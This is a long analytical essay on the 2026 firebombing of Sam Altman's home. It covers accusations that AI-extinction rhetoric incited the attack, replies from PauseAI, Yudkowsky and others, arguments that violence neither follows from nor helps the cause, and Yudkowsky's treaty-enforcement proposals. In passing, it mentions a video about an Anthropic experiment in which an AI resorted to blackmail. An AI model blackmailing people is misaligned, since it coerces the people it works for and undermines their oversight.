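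Critics had made this argument before anyone attacked Altman. After the lockdown of OpenAI's offices in November 2025, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* pointed to statements in which the Stop AI co-founder at the centre of the alarm suggested that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". This adds negligence to the charge. If campaigners had already seen one of their own reason this way, they had been warned of the danger and needed to change how they spoke, as well as condemn violence when it came.

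Some advocates were meanwhile trying to make the message more frightening. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an event in Berkeley, California, where people worried about AI coached social-media creators on how to reach a mass audience. One speaker, Drew Spartz, said his video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views. He said stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". ControlAI, a British campaign group, has worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". None of this encourages violence, but it is hard to aim for primal fear in an audience of millions and also maintain that the audience will take in only the policy proposal.

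Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected more narrowly to the certainty with which some people predict extinction and to their habit of calling opponents murderers and traitors. He said the pause movement leaders' condemnations of violence sounded to him like the "this is not financial advice" that people add to a stock tip. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that activism by non-experts was no longer worthwhile. Experts were already talking about the risks, he said, so more activists would add little, and each further push made an outbreak of violence more likely.

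### How the campaigners replied

On the day of the attack, the Future of Life Institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI had more to explain because the suspect had used its Discord server. Weiss-Blatt called him "an active PauseAI member" in a post of 11 April, which longform.social reproduces, and Tan wrote that the suspect held six "community roles" on the server.

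PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* denied that the suspect had ever held a role in the group, joined a campaign, attended an event or received its support. That could be true even if he had six roles on Discord. A Discord role is a tag on a user's account that a server can assign automatically or let people choose, so it need not be a position in the organisation. Tan also complained that PauseAI had deleted the suspect's messages after the attack. PauseAI said a moderator began removing them, as its moderators do whenever they ban someone, and stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them.

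PauseAI then argued that movements like its own make violence less likely. Without them, it said, frightened people would act alone rather than fall silent, with nobody "urging restraint or offering peaceful paths for action". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This may be right, but it is as much a guess about cause and effect as the accusation it answers. Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's server for about two years and the peaceful options there did not stop him, but nobody can count how many others they have stopped.

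Stop AI made its strongest point when it said that Moreno-Gama had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned from its forum, received "a firm 'yes'" and never posted there again. The exchange took place several months before the attack.

Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She told Goldman that she had gone back and forth between "democratic change through democratic means" and answering for a stranger's crime. She complained of "being really smeared with a connection to this event", and pointed out that the server belonged to the global organisation and that her own group, PauseAI US, organises through other channels.

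On 13 April, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) gave the fullest reply of any leading advocate. He mainly argued that violence against one executive or company cannot stop superintelligence, because others would carry on the work, whereas a law that applied everywhere might. He accepted that a movement's leaders have some duty to ask their people to behave, and wrote that his side's leaders were begging them to. But he argued that no movement can succeed every time, given how common mental illness is, and that society should not let important speech be "held hostage to the whim of any madman".

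Yudkowsky rejected the charge of *stochastic terrorism*, the disputed idea that hostile public speech makes violence by some unknown listener statistically likely even if nobody calls for it. He thinks applying this idea to the AI debate would be especially foolish because silence would do so much harm. In his view, current AI could already do as much damage as a hostile state, and the public needs to be able to criticise the companies that build it and to criticise their leaders by name.

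Critics noticed that Yudkowsky kept saying violence would not work. Tan took this to mean that his restraint was "strategic, not moral". An accelerationist who posts as "Accelerate Harder" made a similar complaint about the movement's condemnations in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, answered in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that almost everyone already agrees such violence is immoral, so writers concentrate on the less obvious point that it would not work. He says in the same essay that an attack would be wrong even if it worked. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack in moral terms without discussing whether it was effective. The complaint therefore describes Yudkowsky's emphasis but not the movement as a whole. His emphasis also has a practical use, because someone convinced that killing is justified may no longer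 listen to moral objections but might still listen to the argument that it would achieve nothing.

Other advocates conceded more. Mowshowitz told fellow advocates to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies "brought this on themselves", even if they believe it. He criticised PauseAI for using its statement on the attack to present itself as the peaceful path, because he thought doing so risked inflaming matters for little gain. He also called a statement by one of Stop AI's ousted founders "quite bad". He would keep the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because it describes cause and effect and blames no one. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, thought it inappropriate to blame the safety community but said that people can misread arguments about such high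 stakes as justifying extreme action. He wanted continuing work to prevent radicalisation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* went further and suggested that the attack "may have been a foreseeable consequence" of the way a technical community had raised the alarm.

Mowshowitz's distinction between describing a danger and assigning guilt is useful, but a listener can easily infer guilt from the description. If everyone dies when anyone builds superintelligence, and a few well-known people say they are trying to build it, it is a short step to calling them killers. His rule would at least keep speakers from taking that step for the listener.

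### The counter-charges

People who replied to Krishnan on X pointed out that AI executives had been predicting disaster for years. Casey Newton collected examples in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. In 2014 Elon Musk said, "We are summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newton concluded that public hostility to AI "was co-created by the people building the systems". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked.

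Executives have also frightened people about their livelihoods. Angelo recalls Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Gizmodo described the warnings as partly a sales tactic and noted that the people who issued them were now telling everyone else to calm down.

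The best evidence for this counter-charge comes from the suspect's own writing. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that his manifesto cited Amodei's forecast that extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 and his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The suspect's earlier posts cited Musk along with Yudkowsky. If these citations show where his fear came from, some of it came from people who run AI companies.

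A critic could still blame the campaigners because their message differs from the executives'. Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four and says his company is working to reduce it, while Yudkowsky says everyone will die unless governments stop the companies. Yudkowsky's message gives a frightened person less reason to trust that somebody is dealing with the problem. This is close to Ball's point about certainty.

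*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) applies the charge to the AI industry. Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University who studies extremism, argues that people who think an apocalypse is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts, and that industry leaders have often been the first to describe AI in such terms. She wants them to be open about dangers but keep to facts. That advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the camps disagree about whether a high risk of extinction is a fact.

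Other writers emphasized powerlessness more than fear. Mauro Lubrano, the researcher of anti-technology extremism, compared the present with the time of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. He told Goldman that they turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about how employers were introducing the machines. On this view, executives do harm when they present advanced AI as inevitable, whatever the public wants. Newton pointed out that while Altman praised the democratic process, OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor then vetoed, lobbied for weaker rules in the European Union, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

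*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) also considers the role of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Robert Wright thinks neither Brockman nor Yudkowsky bears moral responsibility for the firebombing. But in guessing what moved the attacker, he sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the impression that rich men were keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. Wright presents this only as a guess, and nothing in the published descriptions of the suspect's document concerns blocked legislation.

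Accelerationists use apocalyptic language too. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen argued that slowing AI costs lives and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A Fortune article (2023) described his optimism as closer to blind faith than to argument. In 2026 he condemned similar reasoning, which also held that the stakes were enormous and that opponents' policies would kill people. Mowshowitz reports that some accelerationists have moved from this idea to threats and calls for violence against people who want to delay AI. He also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said that an investor had called for violence against him, though Marcus did not link this to the manifesto. If Andreessen is not responsible for such threats, it is hard to see why a campaigner who never urged violence should be responsible for Moreno-Gama's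 actions.

Yudkowsky accused some accelerationists of goading their opponents into violence because violence would discredit those opponents. Mowshowitz collected examples. One user asked Elmore, "why don't you go bomb a data center?" Others called people who condemned the attack cowards who did not believe their own warnings. Most of these users probably wanted to win an argument, and Yudkowsky himself says they are a few bad apples. Even so, such taunts come closer to urging a crime than anything in PauseAI's statement or the book Krishnan blamed.

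PauseAI also claims to be the target of an organised smear. In February 2026, two months before the attack, it received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was reporting on "escalating anti-AI radicalism" for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Tyler Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found that Chen was a bot and that AI had generated the site's articles attacking critics of the industry. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, the site condemned PauseAI after the firebombing and grouped safety advocates under "anti-technology extremism". Johnston reports that a political fund linked to OpenAI appears to be paying for the site, but this remains an allegation. Most of the people who criticised PauseAI after the attack did so under their own names.

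Some of the loudest approval of the attack came from people with no visible tie to either camp. One Instagram comment, "I hope that Molotov is okay", received 4,631 likes. Mowshowitz described the commenters as members of the general public whose motives were unrelated to existential risk, and said their reaction resembled the one after the head of UnitedHealthcare was killed in 2024. Meanwhile, the people with the largest followings who believed the warnings of extinction were pleading for restraint. If those warnings were the main source of hostility to Altman, one would expect the applause to have come from people who believed them.

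### Logic, incitement and cause

One accusation in Krishnan's short post is that the attack was the "logical outcome" of a belief, meaning that a person who really thinks AI will kill everyone must, to be consistent, approve of violence to stop it. The users who called Elmore's side cowards assumed the same thing, as did the writer Jordan Schachtel, who asked in an essay for Dossier "what kind of ideas convinced someone it was a reasonable thing to do". No fact about Moreno-Gama can settle this claim, because it concerns what follows from the belief, not what one believer did.

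Taken literally, "helped incite" means that advocates urged people to commit crimes, and Andreessen's talk of legal responsibility holds only if they did something like that. Whether they did depends on what they said, to whom and with what intention. Weiss-Blatt's concession about Elmore counts against the charge. Tan's best evidence for it is a remark about people walking to the laboratories to "burn them down", which he attributes to a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He gives neither the date nor the rest of the sentence, and he doesn't show that the suspect ever heard the remark.

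Weiss-Blatt's own accusation is that warnings of extinction make violence more likely, whatever the speaker intends and whether or not violence logically follows from the belief. Lehane's remark about consequences, Altman's first thoughts about The New Yorker and Abrams's criticism of the executives are also about cause. This accusation could be true even if the other two are false, because a disturbed listener can wrongly conclude that violence is justified from words nobody meant as encouragement.

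In much of the April argument, people answered claims their opponents had not made. PauseAI's condemnation of violence is a good reply to a charge of incitement, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's point. Yudkowsky's argument that violence would fail answers the logical claim, but it helps with the causal claim only if the people most likely to be violent read it and are persuaded. Newton's list of quotations refutes none of the three claims, but it means that anyone who believes the causal claim must apply it to Altman as well.

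Even if a causal link were proved, that alone would not mean advocates should stop. Wright suggests that people who know the effects of their words can choose words that do more good and less harm. By that standard, campaigners could stop using "murderer" and lose almost nothing, since the case for a treaty doesn't depend on it. But the claim that AI might kill everyone is their reason for wanting a treaty, so they could not drop it.

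## If someone believes AI may kill everyone, does violence follow?

When Sriram Krishnan called the firebombing a "logical outcome" of believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, he left out some steps. *Taking political violence seriously*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reconstructs them from a conversation with a friend of the writer. The friend thought that people should do everything they can to stop something terrible, and that violence works because it scares researchers away and makes the public pay attention. Put more generally, the argument runs:

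1. AI development will probably cause human extinction.
2. Violence is permissible to prevent so great a harm.
3. Violence would reduce the risk.
4. Therefore, violence is justified.

The conclusion needs all three premises. Someone who expects extinction has no reason to attack anyone if they think killing is always wrong, or if they expect violence to fail. Even someone who accepts all three premises must also believe that peaceful campaigning would do less good, since hardly anyone thinks violence is justified when a harmless method would work as well. People who warn of extinction assert only the first premise, so Krishnan's "logical outcome" does not follow from what they say.

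### Would violence reduce the risk?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that others would carry on the work after an attack on one executive or company. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would join other companies. He writes that the scarcest resource is advanced chips, which Nvidia would sell to somebody else. Driving the industry out of one country would not help either, he adds, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere.

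He adds that partial success is worth much less here than in other campaigns. Stopping one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but he thinks that if someone stopped 5 per cent of AI research, everyone would still die, slightly later.

One reader objected that a delay might be valuable, because closing Google's laboratory could give governments a few more months to pass laws, or researchers more time to make AI safe. This is a fair objection, and Amodei's case for pacing also assumes that extra time helps. But an attack on a person is unlikely to close a laboratory. A commenter on another post guessed that even if every leading company lost all its top executives, the chance of AI development stopping would be below 1 per cent. That guess fits an industry with several rich competitors in more than one country.

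Attacks on AI researchers might slow AI development more through fear than through the loss of any individual. Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which *Taking political violence seriously* rightly calls a poor analogy. Killing puppies would do nothing to treat cancer, whereas frightened researchers might stop working. The post still concludes that violence on a large enough scale to matter would be harder to organise than a worldwide ban, because thousands of people would have to agree to mass murder and keep it secret, while supporters of a ban can work openly and start with smaller laws.

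Violence could also make the danger worse. *You can't trust violence*, an April 2026 essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, predicts that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. The writer also expects it to encourage *securitisation*, in which governments treat a political dispute as a security threat, making public oversight and international cooperation harder. This would especially hurt efforts to secure a treaty, because rival states would have to let outsiders inspect their most advanced laboratories, and a government that regards those laboratories as terrorist targets is likely to become more secretive about them.

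Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a treaty has a 10 per cent chance of being adopted, and that it would cut the risk of extinction from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The total risk is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the risk under it:

(0.10 × 0.10) + (0.90 × 0.50) = 0.46, or 46 per cent.

Now suppose that an attack lowers the treaty's chance to 8 per cent and changes nothing else:

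(0.08 × 0.10) + (0.92 × 0.50) = 0.468, or 46.8 per cent.

If violence backfires and raises the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.8 percentage points, that amounts to an expected 64 million extra deaths in a world of about eight billion people. The stakes that seem to justify violence also make even a small increase in risk very harmful.

Different guesses reverse the result. If the attack raised the treaty's chance to 12 per cent, perhaps by drawing attention to the issue, total risk would fall to 45.2 per cent. If it lowered the treaty's chance to 8 per cent but also delayed AI enough to cut the no-treaty risk from 50 to 49 per cent, total risk would be about 45.9 per cent, slightly better than with no attack. Although the example can't prove that violence would fail, it shows that an attacker would need to predict the political effects of his crime to within a percentage point or two,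 which nobody can do.

### Is violence permissible to prevent extinction?

Most people think it can be right to use force against someone who is about to kill an innocent person, usually provided that the target is responsible for the threat, the force is necessary to stop it, and the harm is in proportion to what it prevents. If AI were about to kill everyone, almost any harm would be in proportion, but the other two conditions are much harder to meet. Each employee of an AI company contributes a little to a risk that many of them believe they are reducing, and nearby guards and families contribute nothing. Force is also hardly necessary while campaigners can still lobby, publish and vote.

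The necessity condition is also a reply to Garry Tan's complaint that Yudkowsky's restraint is "strategic, not moral". *Abortion and Killing in Defense of Others* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015) points out that the objection "it probably won't work" is itself a moral one, because it is part of the necessity condition. If people may kill only when killing is needed to save someone, a killing that would save nobody is murder.

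Some people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences, so they reject the argument for violence. But many who believe in a strong right not to be killed make an exception for preventing a catastrophe, and extinction would be the greatest catastrophe. To persuade them, advocates need another reason against violence, and they most often argue that people judge such cases badly.

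Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's feeling that a murder would save the tribe is weak evidence that it would. His remedy is the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He deliberately does not word it as a ban on murder that only seems to help the tribe, because everyone who breaks such a rule thinks the benefit is real in their own case.

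### The unilateralist's curse

Even unselfish people have reason to distrust themselves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group of unselfish people will take harmful actions too often if each of them can act alone.

Their model has *N* people, any of whom could take some action that affects everybody. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows its true value, *V*, so each person makes an estimate, which equals *V* plus a random error. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, so that *V* is below zero. A person will wrongly decide to act if their error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the probability of this *p*. The probability that one person correctly holds back is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself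 *N* times. The probability that at least one person acts is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the action does one unit of harm and people's errors in judging its value follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four people, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 20. Most people in the group judge correctly, but the action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its benefits by enough.

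Even if its members had much better judgement, a large group would probably include someone who wrongly concluded that an attack was a good idea. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of making that mistake, a movement of 10,000 people would almost certainly include someone who did.

Bostrom and colleagues give examples such as a scientist who reveals a dangerous discovery and a country that decides by itself to cool the planet. They don't discuss violence, but an attack on an AI executive has the same structure: many people fear extinction, any of them could attack without asking the others, and all of them would suffer the consequences. If one of them decides that violence would help, he should notice that nearly everyone who shares his fear has decided that it wouldn't. The most likely explanation is that he has misjudged its effects more than they have.

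One solution is to demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where the action is equally likely to be good or bad, each of two people should act only if they estimate its value at 0.54 units or more, and each of four only at one unit or more. A simpler solution is to let the group decide, through existing laws or a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A person can believe that AI will kill everyone, and even that violence would help, and still accept that the decision is not theirs alone.

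The model assumes that people's errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who read the same blogs and forums. If they all make the same mistakes, each additional person adds less danger than the formula implies, but their agreement that violence would fail is also weaker evidence that it would.

A more serious objection is that people who defied the majority have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, as its title suggests. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the relevant vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. The second reply would not justify firebombing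 a house, because it is hard to imagine any wider public voting for that.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If several of them can build superintelligence and each relies on its own estimate of the danger, the most optimistic will go first, even if the others are right to hold back. The argument against a frightened person attacking is therefore also an argument for deciding collectively whether to build superintelligence.

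### Is nonviolence only a calculation?

Critics reply that a commitment to nonviolence is fragile if it depends on estimates that could change. The treaty example shows that a small change would be enough to undo it. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* reported that some readers had asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. Yudkowsky answered that he had not said it would be, and pointed to his 2008 essay.

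The post *Taking political violence seriously* shows what worries the critics. In a footnote, the writer calls violence immoral but "beside the point", because the post is meant for people who think the stakes outweigh that immorality. The writer also says "I can see the argument" for pressing a button that would pause AI indefinitely but kill millions of people, then dismisses the button as unrealistic. A reader who disagreed about what is realistic would find little else in the post to dissuade them from violence.

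The best answer is that people should treat nonviolence as a rule, because calculations about whether violence would help are unreliable. Someone who keeps making them will eventually get one wrong, most likely when frightened, angry or ill. For much the same reason, a recovering alcoholic does better with a rule against drinking than by judging each drink separately. Rule consequentialism, a moral theory, goes further and defines a wrong act as one that breaks the set of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them.

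Yudkowsky admits that his rule is "still ultimately consequentialism", meaning that he defends it by its results, and he would not apply it to an AI whose judgement was reliable. People who are confident in their own judgement might therefore ask why the rule should apply to them. Their confidence can't show that they are exceptions, because people who are badly mistaken also feel confident. This is a good answer for anyone willing to consider it, but it depends on a claim about human psychology that a determined fanatic could deny.

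Condemning violence for several reasons is safer than relying on one. Mowshowitz condemns attacks as immoral, illegal and ineffective, so a follower would have to reject all three reasons before turning violent. *Taking political violence seriously* objects to his phrase "No exceptions" because laws themselves depend on force. But a ban on private violence does not require pacifism, and Yudkowsky himself accepts that states might have to enforce a treaty.

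Another commenter cited Parliament's war against Charles I to argue that force by people outside government can be legitimate when the state leaves them no other recourse. If so, the rule against such force holds only where people can seek change peacefully. Campaigners in the United States plainly can, since senators now openly call for a pause. Congress may reject their case, but they would still be able to make it.

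### Can peaceful advocates mean what they say?

Some critics argue that people who really believed AI would kill everyone would be violent, so peaceful advocates must not believe it. *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, a short forum post, calls this argument "infuriating" because its writer holds that belief and is not violent.

The charge holds only if advocates also believe that violence is permissible and would help, and most of them reject at least one of those beliefs. A commenter on the post wrote that a would-be attacker must assume that the violence would change whether or when the disaster happens, that the targets within reach have some control over it, and that any backlash would not make the disaster more likely.

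Refraining from violence would be weak evidence that someone doesn't believe AI may kill everyone, because most people fear prison and find it very hard to hurt someone. Yudkowsky points out that people in 1945 could expect a nuclear war without attacking the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would not have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Some people who expected a war worked on international controls instead.

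Advocates' peaceful actions are a better test of their sincerity. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. *You can't trust violence* recounts its author's phone calls to AI companies to warn their security teams about the Stop AI co-founder whose colleagues feared he might attack. Someone who wants to stop these companies but helps protect them evidently thinks an attack would be wrong or make matters worse.

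The forum post still finds the charge partly sensible, because people are right to be wary of ideas that seem to demand drastic action. It compares this wariness to an immune system. But wariness can't show whether AI is dangerous. The friend in *Taking political violence seriously* insisted that superintelligence was impossible because he felt that believing in it would make him want to kill the people building it. That fear is a reason for him to seek help or advice, but it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence can be built.

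### The comparison with abortion

Opponents of abortion have faced the same accusations for decades. The Gospel Coalition's *You Asked* reports that most of them regard abortion as legal mass murder, comparable to the Holocaust. Most also condemn violence against clinics, according to FindLaw's *Abortion Clinic Violence*. After a shooting at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs, The Week's *The moral madness at the heart of the pro-life movement* suggested that many of them refrain from violence because they "don't actually believe what they're saying". In Stand to Reason's *Killing Abortionists*, an abortion opponent answers that support for killing doctors "simply does not follow" from the belief that abortion is murder, though he thinks a duty to work to end abortion does.

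The comparison makes it harder to call AI campaigners insincere without saying the same of millions of abortion opponents. But sincere people can be inconsistent, and Williams (2022), in *On anti-abortion violence*, argues that strict opponents of abortion are. He imagines a country where thousands of sedated, unwanted children are killed in lightly guarded camps and peaceful protest has failed. He thinks nearly everyone would allow a resistance movement to use force against the camps. If a fetus has the same moral status as a child, he sees no good way to avoid the same conclusion about clinics, short of extreme pacifism.

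Williams does not recommend violence, and he considers that conclusion so plainly unacceptable that it counts against the strict view of abortion. Philosophers often test moral claims, such as claims about the status of a fetus, against firm moral convictions. The same test can't show that warnings about AI are false, even if they would justify terrorism, because whether people could control a superintelligence is a factual question.

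Philosophers have answered Williams's challenge in several ways, and only some of the answers help AI campaigners. Hershenov and Reed (2021) deny that people may always use violence to save the innocent, which would apply to AI as well. They also argue that abortion resembles refusing someone life-saving aid, and that it is wrong to kill those who kill to avoid giving such aid. This second argument doesn't help AI campaigners, because building a dangerous machine is nothing like refusing aid. Two arguments in Simkulet's *Against Anti-Abortion Violence* (2024) apply easily to AI. Simkulet argues that women would seek abortions elsewhere, less safely, if attackers destroyed the clinics, and that an attacker who was mistaken about abortion would be killing innocent people, which is what he opposes.

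In some ways, AI campaigners can argue against violence more easily than abortion opponents can. Williams notes that a single doctor may perform more than 1,000 abortions a year, so an abortion opponent could believe that stopping one doctor would save many lives, even if the practice continued elsewhere. On Yudkowsky's account, stopping one AI researcher would save nobody. The deaths that AI campaigners fear are also in the future, so there is time to pass a law, and the forecast may be wrong. But they say that everyone will die, including the potential attacker and his family, which gives a frightened person a stronger motive than defending strangers would.

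Respect for democracy gives both movements another reason for restraint, but it is harder to rely on once a group starts to break the law. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* made this point about Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group. Someone who thinks abortion is murder might still refuse to kill because he lives in a democracy under the rule of law. That reason is much weaker once he decides that democratic laws cannot legitimately stop him from saving babies. PauseAI can appeal to the law because it rejects all illegal protest, but Stop AI practises civil disobedience, so it needs a separate conviction that hurting people is wrong.

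## Where is the line between advocating a policy and inciting harm?

Pause advocates who reject violence still want laws, and governments enforce laws by force when people refuse to obey. Critics usually make this point by citing one sentence Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 about an airstrike. They were still citing it after the attack on Altman's home.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in 2023

TIME published Yudkowsky's article on 29 March 2023. He was responding to the open letter that called for a six-month halt. He had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and cap the computing power anyone could use for a training run. They would lower the cap as training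 methods improved, and track every GPU sold.

Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if preventing large training runs required it. He was asking governments to act together once a ban existed, and did not ask his readers to attack anything.

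Vice described Eliezer Yudkowsky as asking people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the likelihood that his own prescriptions would cause a nuclear war. The description is hostile but close to what he wrote, since he ranked preventing extinction above preventing "a full nuclear exchange". Other opponents shortened his proposal to "bombing datacenters", a phrase he says he never used. The phrase leaves out that governments would be enforcing a treaty, so a foreign policy proposal sounds like advice to an individual bomber.

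In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky also calls "nuking datacenters" a fabricated quotation, though he had once come closer to saying it than he remembered. In a podcast interview before the article, he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty to enforce a ban with nuclear weapons. He later withdrew the example and apologised, explaining that he had been picturing a world that had survived, not proposing a policy. The article does not suggest a nuclear strike. Two days after it appeared, he added that he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after a conventional strike, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

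Yudkowsky defended the airstrike sentence mainly as a matter of honesty. He wrote that any law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions "that will starve families" or a war that kills people. He cited George Orwell, who thought that vague language helped brutal policies win support by hiding the harm they did. Yudkowsky invited critics to argue that the harm from his ban would outweigh its benefits, but called it "hysteria" to treat a call for a treaty as a call for violence. He also thought bluntness had a practical use, because wars have started when one government misjudged what another would fight over. His example in 2026 was Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait in 1990 after apparently misreading American diplomats.

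This is a good answer to the charge that he was urging crime. It leaves open whether the policy is wise, or even lawful.

### From the article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they predict that governments would want to join a ban once they understood that superintelligence would kill their own people too. They think a state would defect only if it misjudged the odds, for instance if it believed AI had a 95 per cent chance of making it rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If a state pressed ahead, they write, the signatories might have to use military force. They would accept "even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

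MIRI's researchers have turned this into treaty language. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that GPT-4 took more than 10^25, so the ban would start at less than a tenth of that. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

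Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. A state could act if it had credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military action.

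Under the draft, such actions must also be necessary and proportionate, must not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and must stop once the threat is gone. The attacking state has to say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other signatories promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit, but they spell theirs out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because written conditions make abuse harder. But the check on abuse looks weak. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would review each action afterwards and decide by unanimous consent. The United States could therefore apparently block a finding against itself if it bombed a data centre without good reason. An otherwise similar version on the book's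 website, *Article XII*, at least requires the council to report to a conference of all the member states.

### Is enforcement by a state different from private violence?

In 2026 Yudkowsky said that lawful force differs from private violence in whether people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes can expect the tax authorities to leave them alone. Under the law he wants, Sam Altman would have to fear only the authorities he already lives under, and could avoid trouble with them by not building superintelligence. Employees of an AI company can't avoid private attackers this way, because they cannot know which job, product or remark will provoke an attack, or who will carry it out.

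Liron Shapira, who debates AI risk online, argues that any serious proposal for government involves force as a last resort. He says he is not calling for violence when he supports a strictly enforced treaty, since nobody gets hurt unless someone breaks it. Most people accept this reasoning about ordinary law. A campaigner for a speed limit is not calling for violence, even though a driver who ignores every fine and then fights the police may be injured.

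The comparison with ordinary law works well for an American company that breaks an American statute, since inspectors, courts and police would deal with it without an airstrike. It works less well for a country that never joined the treaty, because countries are generally bound only by treaties they have accepted. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that an alliance threatening to strike a non-member would be "extraordinary". The people inside the targeted building might also have had no say in their government's choice.

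He offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The raid shows that states sometimes attack dangerous facilities in other countries, but it is a poor example of lawful force because the UN Security Council, with American support, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen. Applying it to a training run that might later produce a dangerous machine would stretch it much further.

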